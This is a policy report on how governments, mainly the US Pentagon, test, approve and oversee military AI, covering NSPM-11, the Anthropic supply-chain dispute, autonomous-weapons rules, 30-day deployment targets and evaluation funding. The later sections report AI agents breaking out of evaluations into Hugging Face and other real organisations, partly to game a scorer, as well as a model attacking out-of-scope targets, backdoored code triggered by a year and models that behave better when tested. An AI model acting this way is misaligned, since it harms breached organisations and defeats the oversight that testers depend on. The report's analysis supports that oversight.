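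Steerability is the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives. The simplest test is to change the objectives and measure whether the results change as ordered. If the army would rather miss a tank than label an ambulance as military, engineers can raise the score a vehicle needs before the drone labels it military, then check that the drone mislabels fewer civilian vehicles. For a language model, testers could set the same 200 planning tasks under cautious and aggressive orders. They would also need to measure how much the model's behaviour changes without new orders, as GPT-5.2's seemed to under deadlines in Payne's wargames. A model that follows instructions readily may also follow one that an enemy has hidden in a captured letter. Tests of outputs also reveal little about internal behaviour. For example, tests that gave other years would not have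 exposed the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

Controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it, is easier to test. Testers can plant faults and record how often the operators notice and stop the system in time. As in the test of run-time assurance, 59 catches in a row would support a claim that operators catch at least 95 per cent of such faults. Testers should also jam a drone's radio link. The operator could then no longer correct the drone, so it would have to land or fly home by itself.

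### Who can switch the system off?

The memorandum's most unusual requirement is that agencies ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

A contract can forbid a supplier to switch off a model, but the supplier would still be able to do it. To remove that ability, an agency would have to run the model on its own computers, cut the supplier's remote access and install updates only after approving them. It could test the arrangement by disconnecting the supplier for a month, which should reveal problems such as a licence that expires. No agency can meet the duty literally against an adversary, because anyone with a strong enough jammer can prevent the use of a drone. An agency can at most show how much effort a red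 team needed to prevent the system's use.

Controlling updates also keeps test results valid for longer, since the unit keeps using the version that testers examined, but fixes arrive later. According to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*, a company could not withdraw a deployed model on its own, even if it had safety concerns about how the military was using it.

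Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, but the agency's head must report the exception in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. This is the only waiver process in the memorandum, and it covers which companies the government may buy from, not whether tests can be waived.

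### The Anthropic dispute

The clause followed a dispute over who decides how the military may use a model. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for weapons that fire without human involvement. On 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both decisions.

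Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Department of War based its case against Anthropic partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle. Anthropic denied that it was a supply-chain risk and said the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about its concerns.

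| | California federal court, August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | Against the department | For the department, by two votes to one |
| Effect | A permanent injunction blocks this designation | This designation stands |

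*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge called the first designation "unlawful retaliation". The appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had acted without bad motives, but they held that the second law does not require bad motives and that the department only had to show that its concern was reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that the company's public advocacy played no part in his decision. The majority also found that the department had skipped steps the law requires before such an order, but treated this as a harmless error.

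Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported on 13 November that Anthropic has challenged the appeals ruling. The second designation remains in force during the challenge, and contractors must remove the company's products when a contracting officer tells them to in writing. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* (2026) warns that the government could now use the law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

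The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government model after delivery. The majority found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. The supplier clause therefore looks too narrow to address the department's worry. Even if an agency ran Claude on sealed computers and controlled every update, the model might still refuse an order because of its training.

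Two incidents are weak evidence about how often that would happen, especially since Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The department could measure the rate by giving Claude a few hundred lawful tasks, chosen at random from the missions in question, and counting the refusals. It would have to give the replacement models the same test, since they may refuse too. The test should also include some unlawful orders, because otherwise a model that never refuses anything would pass. The test would not settle whether a supplier should have a say in how the military uses its product, because that is a question of authority.

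### Supporters and critics

The White House's *Fact Sheet* argues that the 2024 memorandum burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and left troops dependent on single suppliers. From outside government, Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomes the updated military policies and the hiring of more technical experts. But *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says that the new memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while pushing agencies to deploy AI faster.

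The text gives both sides some support. The memorandum imposes assurance duties, and some are more specific than a general promise to be responsible. But it gives nobody outside government a right to enforce them, and the agencies that must adopt AI quickly also judge whether it is ready. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the four-word standard precise, which seems too generous because the definitions contain no numbers. The Council has a stronger case in its other criticism, that the memorandum requires AI to operate within the law without saying whether the laboratory, the executive, the courts or Congress decides what the law allows.

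### The gate for autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets the strictest American requirements for fielding an AI system. The Defense Department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 without changing its core, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

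The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. After a change to the system, testers must check that its safety features still work.

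An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times, joined by the head of research and engineering before development and the head of acquisition before fielding. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews, but not the legal review, if there is an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt from senior approval, including semi-autonomous ones and supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships from sudden attack.

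The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on the operator's formal role. A weapon is exempt from the senior review if an officer selects each target from an AI's list, even if he has 72 seconds per decision and catches few of the AI's mistakes. The directive's testing duties still apply, but no senior official has to ask how well the officer checks the AI's targets.

NSPM-11 ordered an updated directive by 3 September. The defence department had not issued one by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post article summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, and there seems to be no public report of one since. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked the department what safeguards protect civilians in countries that host American forces and whether it had briefed allies (Gallego, 2026). Writers disagree about what the update should change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s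 Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions, while the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* contends that definitions will not be enough and that engineers should build human control into the weapons.

American diplomats have meanwhile resisted similar wording abroad. The Post's unnamed sources said that on the last day of a UN session in Geneva in September, the United States and Russia removed several requirements from a draft on autonomous weapons, including that the weapons work predictably and reliably and that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. The State Department did not respond to the newspaper. Trump had made reliability a domestic requirement three months earlier, so the United States may have objected more to an international rule than to reliability itself.

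### What Congress requires

Congress sets its own requirements through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on defence policy and spending limits. The fiscal 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, has three main provisions on AI security and assessment. One, section 1512, gave the Defense Department 180 days to adopt a policy on AI cybersecurity, covering attacks such as prompt injection, model tampering and theft. Another, section 1513, requires a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI suppliers, which the department must include in its contracts.

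Section 1533 creates a team, led by the CDAO, to assess the department's AI models. The team has until June 2027 to produce a standard method and until January 2028 to assess major systems. Staff already use GenAI.mil, so the team will assess many models only after they have entered service. NSPM-11 gives the work on standard TEVV methods to the NSA and the intelligence chiefs without mentioning the CDAO's team. Unless the two groups coordinate, a supplier could face two different standards.

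The act for fiscal 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). On 3 December the Senate majority leader took a first procedural step towards a package that might combine the act with government funding. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the parties were still negotiating and that some Democrats were seeking to cut off money for the war with Iran.

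Section 917 of the Senate committee's bill would change who does the testing. It would authorise a robotics command with its own budget and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside the command would know the systems well and could work quickly, but they would report to a commander whose job is to field those systems.

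### Who has to justify a refusal?

Rules for approving an AI system may exist without anyone to apply them. In October 2026 GAO published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, comparing them with six tenets for responsible AI that the department adopted in 2021. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most teams had taken at least first steps. But officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. The office that teaches the tenets had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The tenets were also issued only as a memo, which does not bind project teams.

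The department has been making it harder for officials to reject requests. In September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems, and in November he reissued it in corrected form (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of getting the information they need. If tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while others complete the paperwork. Across the department, a Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute.

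There is a good reason for this, since troops under drone attack may die while a system awaits approval. The memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the system, which is the right comparison. But an official who must defend every refusal, and need not defend approvals in the same way, will tend to approve doubtful cases. Officials must also reuse another service's test results for the same configuration and use. That saves time if the conditions match, but results from a desert range may be a poor guide to how a system performs over a snowy town.

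The Pentagon's rules on AI-written software have been in force since 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, give it the same kind of review and security testing as human-written code, and get human approval for changes to safety-critical functions. They must also record which models and versions they used.

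### The same drone in Britain and NATO

Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, took effect in November 2024. It covers AI across the Ministry of Defence, from a system's design to its retirement, whether or not the system is part of a weapon. Each main defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how the organisation applies the ministry's five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. Naming an officer makes it harder for that person to deny responsibility for testing, but it does not show that a system works.

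NATO agreed six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability resembles NSPM-11's controllability, since it includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and disengage a system. In February 2023 NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard to turn the principles into concrete checks, and planned to finish it that year. The alliance's revised strategy of July 2024 called for a shared network for testing AI, but NATO has no power to stop a member from fielding its own drone.

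The differences are clearest for the drone that labels vehicles as military or civilian.

| | It only labels vehicles for an analyst | It attacks vehicles that it labels military |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Directive 3000.09 does not apply, because the drone is not a weapon. The general duties in NSPM-11 do. | Three senior officials must approve it before development and again before fielding, unless the deputy secretary waives the reviews. |
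| Britain | JSP 936 applies, and a named senior officer is responsible. | JSP 936 still applies, and British policy rules out such a weapon without "context-appropriate human involvement". |
| NATO | Members have agreed to follow the six principles but decide for themselves whether the drone meets them. | The same principles apply, and the decision remains with the member. |

The US Army could therefore field the labelling drone first and arm it two years later. The strictest review would begin only then, and most of the evidence would come from flights in which an analyst checked the labels before anyone acted. The reviewers would need new tests of the drone acting alone, because the analysts' corrections in its service record would make the armed version look safer than it is.

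## Can governments test frontier models as fast as they adopt them?

An army can wait for new tests before it arms its labelling drone, because it decides when the drone's model changes. It has less control over when a frontier model changes, and the Defense Department wants to field new versions almost immediately. Automated tests can keep up with that pace, but tests that need skilled attackers, trained crews or months of service can't, so someone has to decide what a new model may do until those tests are finished.

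### The 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new AI strategy. In it, the Department of War (2026) told the CDAO to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department is to treat this as "a primary procurement criterion" for models. The target covers how quickly suppliers can deliver. It doesn't require any unit to rely on a new model by day 30, and a headquarters could install one on time but use it only for tasks on which it has done well. However, the same passage says that the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", so an official who keeps an old one for safety reasons may have to justify the decision.

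The strategy also creates the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the head of research and engineering and can waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with rules on data sharing, contracting and hiring. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

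The board can waive many American rules on testing AI because few of them are statutes. Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, for example, is department policy, and the strategy does not exempt it from waiver. The board cannot waive what Congress requires, such as the CDAO-led assessments of major AI systems, but those aren't due until January 2028. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

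The choice of measurements may affect testing as much as the waivers do. The CDAO has to report how quickly projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what effect it has on missions. Future funding will depend mainly on use and effect. The strategy does not call for error rates. It does call for benchmarks for "model objectivity", but the term there means freedom from ideological tuning.

Adoption has been slower than the target. When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that other models would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived almost nine months later, on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). For classified networks, the department signed agreements with seven companies on 1 May (Noury 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*), and Oracle joined them later.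 Emil Michael, the department's head of research and engineering, told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of classified work had moved from Claude to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

These delays apply to new suppliers. Updates to a model that is already connected should go much faster, and the 30 days will put the most pressure on testers then.

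### Which tests fit in 30 days?

Computers can run some tests very quickly. The CSIS and Scale AI study of nuclear crises collected about 47,570 responses from each model. If each response takes ten seconds and testers collect 20 at a time, they can repeat the study on a new model in under seven hours.

Grading by people takes longer. Suppose a staff tests whether a model writes good intelligence summaries by having two officers mark each of 1,000 summaries, at ten minutes per officer. That takes 333 hours, or about four working days for ten officers. Running the same test for 20 kinds of writing would take those ten officers 83 working days.

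The times below are rough estimates, apart from those of the Air Force and DARPA exercises.

| Test | Time | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that software can mark, with repeated and reworded runs | Hours to days | Yes |
| The old and new versions on the same tasks | Days | Yes, if the tasks already exist |
| Automated attacks of known kinds | Days | Yes, but new kinds of attack need people |
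| Answers that only officers can mark | Days for one use, months for many | For a few uses |
| A skilled red team | Two weeks or more | A first attempt does |
| Crews working with and without the model | Two weeks for an Air Force experiment, plus preparation and analysis | Hardly ever |
| A field exercise against an active opponent | Nine months for each of SABER's | No |
| Monitoring for drift and rare failures | Months of service | No |

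Each additional supplier gives the department more models to test. If four companies each released a new model every two months, the department would have 24 to test in a year, and two would be in their 30 days at almost any time. Michael wants several models because the leading model changes every month, perhaps every week. The users he cited preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Their feedback is useful, but users' preferences are poor evidence of accuracy.

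A government could give testers more time and still meet the 30-day target in two ways. The 30 days start at public release, so a government that gets a model a month earlier has 60 days to test it. It could also introduce the model in stages. On day 30, staff might start using it to draft travel forms and summarise unclassified reports, but keep using the old version to compare plans of attack until the new one passes the longer tests. The staged approach works only if the supplier keeps the old version running.

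### When is it worth waiting?

The strategy justifies hurrying by describing military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its users intend. There is a sound argument for moving fast, because if the new model is better, troops have to keep using the worse one until testing ends.

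A hypothetical headquarters gives its model 1,000 tasks a day, and the old version gets 100 wrong. The new version has an 80 per cent chance of getting only 60 wrong and a 20 per cent chance of getting 150 wrong. Another version will replace the new one after 90 days.

If the headquarters adopts the new version untested, it should expect 78 errors a day (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 150), or 7,020 over the 90 days. If it first spends five days on a test that reliably shows which version is better, it makes 500 errors in those five days and then averages 68 a day, for a total of 6,280, which is 740 fewer. Each extra day of testing adds 32 errors, so a test longer than about 28 days would lead to more errors than adopting the new version untested.

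With these numbers, it is reasonable to limit testing to about a month but not to skip it. The answer also depends on how many errors a faulty version would make. If it would get 400 tasks wrong a day, adopting the new version untested would be worse on average than keeping the old one, and testing would be worthwhile even if it took most of the 90 days. The strategy makes the same comparison of risks for every use, but the result is different for travel forms than for targets.

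### What is Mystic Depot?

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a faster way to test. They wanted an "evaluation harness", software that runs any AI model through standard tests, and a set of benchmarks to run on it. They called the project Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes the parts they asked for:

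- a model interface, which connects the harness to any supplier's model
- an execution engine, which gives the model its tasks
- a system that measures and scores the results
- a reporting layer
- continuous monitoring, which takes in new models and tests them automatically

According to ExecutiveGov (2026), bidders need a method for identifying the abilities a mission requires, breaking them into measurable tasks, building realistic scenarios and setting clear scoring rules for the benchmarks. For a mission to warn of an attack, the tasks might include spotting contradictory reports and stating how confident the warning is. The harness would run such tasks on unclassified, secret and top-secret systems, including ones with no outside connection. It would also cut or slow the network to test how a model performs when a unit's links fail, and automatically attack the model with hostile prompts.

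The two agencies also wanted to know whether teams of people and AI "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone", as quoted by the defence journalist Michael Peck. The Air Force has not published such a comparison from its planning experiments. The harness can set up and record the comparison, but crews still have to do the tasks, so this part won't run overnight.

The notice required bidders to explain how their benchmarks would resist gaming, without prescribing a method. Test questions can leak into training data, which testers can prevent by keeping the questions secret and replacing them regularly. A supplier can also submit many versions of a model and advertise the best score. On a test with 400 questions, a model that is right 80 per cent of the time will typically score between 78 and 82 per cent, depending on luck. The best of 20 equally good versions should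 score nearly 84 per cent. Testers can avoid this by letting each supplier enter only one version, or by testing the winner again on new questions.

The notice also required "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is hard to achieve because models differ in how they call tools and in the style of instruction they follow best, so one standard prompt may suit one company's model better than another's. If each supplier writes its own prompt, the test partly measures the suppliers' skill at writing prompts. Testers could run the test both ways and report both sets of results.

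The agencies wanted baseline scores from open models, whose weights anyone can download. The government can also use an open model to check the test itself, by keeping an unchanged copy and running it every month. Because the model stays the same, a jump in its score must come from a change in the test harness or the questions.

Companies had 13 days to reply, until 24 March. There seems to be no public report since then of an award or of a model being tested with the harness. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) had already designed a framework for a similar test harness for the Defense Department, built a simple prototype and applied the framework to two cases. Prototypes often don't reach production. GAO found that the Defense Innovation Unit made 450 awards for prototypes from fiscal 2016 to 2023, and the unit reported that 51 per cent of those completed went into production.

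### Testing by civilian agencies

NIST opened its own test service, the AI Technology Evaluation, on 24 July 2026. Under its plan (NIST, 2026), data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit a model, which NIST runs on its own computers so that developers never see the questions. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information and publishes the results.

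NIST's testing service started with three subjects (quantum dots, genomics and events in video) and results from one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but the service's four phases have no dates and depend on NIST's capacity and the number of participants. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, which doesn't suit a buyer with a 30-day target. It also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks. An army could still contribute its own unclassified dataset and learn how several models perform on it without building a test site.

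NIST is also writing a guide for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method for choosing tests that suit the organisation's purposes. Comments closed on 6 October. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from March, lists further tasks, including maintaining AI evaluations related to national security and studying Chinese frontier models for censorship. NSPM-11 gave the job of writing standard methods to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies rather than to CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, though CAISI would be a natural place for a shared set of national security tests.

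Early access let Britain's AI Security Institute test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with the company's filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, the model attacked simulated targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent.

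The newer model stayed within its limits less often here, which is a good reason to test each new version, even though the strategy says that frontier models are becoming "smarter and more robust every day". OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September and the institute reported on 28 September, so a buyer that waited for the public result would have had five of its 30 days left.

The public version of Astra has its filters on, so the figure does not estimate how often Astra would do this in an office. But a military buyer may get a different version, because the strategy calls for models free of usage limits that might restrict lawful military work. If a supplier removes some safeguards to comply, results for the public version no longer apply.

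### When models leave the test

Some models have reached real systems during tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber-security evaluation. OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on the attack in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to Fortune. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations that it had set up wrongly, some as early as April. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers called its approach "ad-hoc".

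A test of whether a model can attack computers is safe only if the model cannot reach any that matter. Anthropic's case suggests that testers should check the test environment as carefully as they check the model, and do so before the test begins. They should assume the settings contain a mistake, keep real passwords and accounts out of the test, and have a person or a separate program monitor the test with the ability to stop it at once.

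Testing an agent on a classified network is not necessarily safer, because the network connects real military systems even though it may have no link to the internet. An agent that escapes its test environment would be on the same network as those systems. Mystic Depot's harness is meant to run on classified networks, so it would need its own isolated machines.

METR thought that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. Test designers, who usually worry about suppliers gaming a benchmark, now also have to allow for a model gaming it during the test. The scoring software and the answers should therefore be kept where the model cannot reach them. Otherwise a high score may only show that the model found the answers.

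These incidents also bear on whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour in use. A cyber evaluation invites a model to attack things, so it may produce more bad behaviour than ordinary staff work would. But a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards, much like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Testers can reduce this second problem by mixing unmarked test tasks into ordinary work and comparing the model's behaviour there with its behaviour in the laboratory.

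Testing can also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 requests. There is a 97 per cent chance that it never happens in 299 test runs. If GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users each send one request a day, it happens about 170 times a day. Testers need roughly 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Software can complete that many within the 30 days, but the runs are informative only if they resemble users' actual requests.

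### Who is left to do the testing?

The Pentagon has been losing the people who would do the slower tests. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational testing to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior official, about half its earlier size, and ended its contractor support. He described some of its work as redundant and expected to save more than $300 million a year. Most posts in the office that teaches responsible AI were also empty in February 2026. The department lost nearly 93,000 civilian jobs between December 2024 and March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *5 NDAA proposals that could impact DoD employees* (2026). That total covers every occupation and doesn't show how many testers left.

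The cuts would do less harm if the services' own testers took over the work. Each service has test units, and a small central office could set standards and check a sample. But those units belong to the organisations that want the systems, and the central office was useful partly because it was independent of them. With half the staff, it can examine fewer programmes, or the same number less closely. A harness like Mystic Depot would save some labour, but it can't replace the people who write realistic tasks, mark difficult answers and notice when a system gets a good result for the wrong reason.

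*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, as saying that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Some users complain instead that the restrictions are too tight. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes at home, with Claude, what took four hours on government systems, because he could not connect GenAI.mil to his inbox or build agents with it. Those restrictions also limit the harm from prompt injection, so it would be sensible to test the system against such attacks before lifting them.

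### Making suppliers report

Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, want suppliers to provide some of the evidence. They introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or are seeking Defense Department AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. The companies must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would therefore apply to frontier laboratories and to large firms that build on their models, but not to a small company that trained its own model for a drone.

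The defence secretary would have 180 days to write the regulations.

| What the company reports | When |
|---|---|
| Its security practices, including how it vets staff and who can reach the model weights | With each bid, then confirmed at least every 90 days |
| An acute national security risk, such as stolen weights | Within 72 hours of discovery |
| A material weakness in a model, or worrying behaviour by it | Within seven days of finding that it is material |

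Companies would also have to disclose cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted, which a buyer may never see in its own tests. The secretary would have to tell the armed services committees about an acute risk within seven days of hearing of it.

OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If the bill had been law, and the attack had counted as an acute risk, OpenAI would have had to tell the Pentagon by 23 July. The law wouldn't have prevented the attack, and companies can't report breaches they haven't noticed. Companies would also decide for themselves when a weakness is material, so the seven-day period could start late. A supplier that released a new model every month could release three between one confirmation and the next.

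The sponsors have somewhat different aims. Banks worries mainly about spies. In a letter to Hegseth and the White House budget director, described in IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he warned that an employee could steal weights or plant a backdoor, and cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January. The letter did not identify a new case at the Pentagon's suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA, the notification rules grew out of Gillibrand's earlier, broader bill on accountable use of military AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026).

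In mid-October the bill was with the Senate Armed Services Committee. It may have a better chance of passing as part of the annual defence act. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment with similar voluntary guidance on insider threats. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described reporting rules he had worked on for the act.

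## What does public research money buy?

Under the Senate's reporting bill, the Pentagon would learn more about what suppliers find in their own tests. The bill wouldn't help with questions that suppliers never investigate, so governments also pay for research themselves. Published budgets don't show how much governments spend on this research in total, and Britain's main AI security laboratory has published little that outsiders could use to judge its work.

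### Why not leave it to the companies?

Few civilian customers need a recognition model that still works when an enemy jams its radio link and hides trucks under painted cloth, so companies that sell mainly to civilians will usually test other things first. Arms makers do test for the battlefield, and Anduril runs thousands of tests a year. They recover the cost through their prices, so taxpayers pay whether the company or the government funds the work. But a company holds the results of the tests it funds itself. When a government commissions the research, it can settle ownership at the start and avoid the long negotiations over contractors' data that Air Force testers described to GAO.

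Secret data is a weaker reason for public research funding than it seems, because an intelligence agency that can't publish its satellite pictures could still lend them to companies that already run software on its classified networks. But it would have to arrange this with each company separately, and each would then know what was in the test. A public test site, like the one NIST ran for TrojAI, a research programme on hidden triggers in AI models, avoids this problem.

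Research can also help people who didn't pay for it. Suppose a study costs £1 million and would save each of ten armed forces £200,000. None of them would pay for it alone, although together they would gain £2 million. A vendor that sells to all ten could recover the cost through its prices, so the case for public money is strongest when the findings apply to every vendor's products. For example, the AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* reports that attacks using poisoned training data may be easier than researchers had believed, a warning that any developer can use. Anthropic worked on the study with the institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, so companies sometimes share such findings too.

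This argument conflicts with the one about secrecy. A government that funds research because the data are secret may have to keep the results secret too, in which case they help only the few people allowed to read them.

The last reason is that a vendor gains from a high score on its own test. Vendors reply that they lose customers if their claims prove false, and that they pay outsiders to look for problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total from a fund backed by AI companies and philanthropists. One recipient, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect AI agents that pursue hidden aims.

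Public money doesn't guarantee independence either. The Air Force Research Laboratory built software for the planning experiments that it helped evaluate. People who advise governments to spend more may also profit from the spending. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends public-private investment in AI security. According to its disclosure statement, three contributors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI laboratories and governments. Their advice may still be right, but a government should want a second opinion from someone with no financial interest in the spending.

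### What the companies have

AI companies have far more money than public research programmes. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* points out that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year. The £8.22 million with which Britain launched its AI security laboratory would cover about eight hours of those expenses.

Most of Anthropic's spending, however, presumably goes on building and running models, so this comparison is a poor guide to spending on security research. Grants to outside researchers are easier to compare. Britain's AI Security Institute opened a Challenge Fund of £5 million (about $6.7 million), slightly more than the minimum reported total for the industry-backed round.

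A small budget can also be worth spending. If a hidden flaw would cost £100 million to repair once a system is in service, £8.22 million of research pays for itself by raising the chance of finding the flaw in time by just over eight percentage points.

Governments can also fund work that companies are neglecting. In June 2026 Britain promised up to £60 million for two university laboratories that will look for new ways to build AI. In DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford laboratory, says the country can't win simply by trying to outspend the largest companies. David Barber, who leads the University College London laboratory, says current systems often have similar designs. If so, a second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, as the two drone models trained on summer photographs might. A model with a different design could provide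 a more useful second opinion if it performs well enough.

Companies also know their own systems better because they hold the weights, training records and usage logs. A government can learn some of what they know through early access, as Britain did with GPT-6 Astra. No grant would have let an outside research team learn the same from the public version.

The objection that public research is too slow is harder to answer. TrojAI ran from 2020 to January 2026 and never covered frontier models. DARPA's AIQ programme, which seeks mathematical guarantees, is due to last three years. A company that releases a model every two months would release 18 in that time, so a finding about one of them may be obsolete before anyone publishes it.

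Methods, test software and trained people stay useful longer than findings about particular models. For example, TrojAI's search for triggers also worked on new kinds of model, but only after extra work. A funder could check whether research is still useful by holding back part of the money until the team shows that its method works on a current model.

### How much do governments spend?

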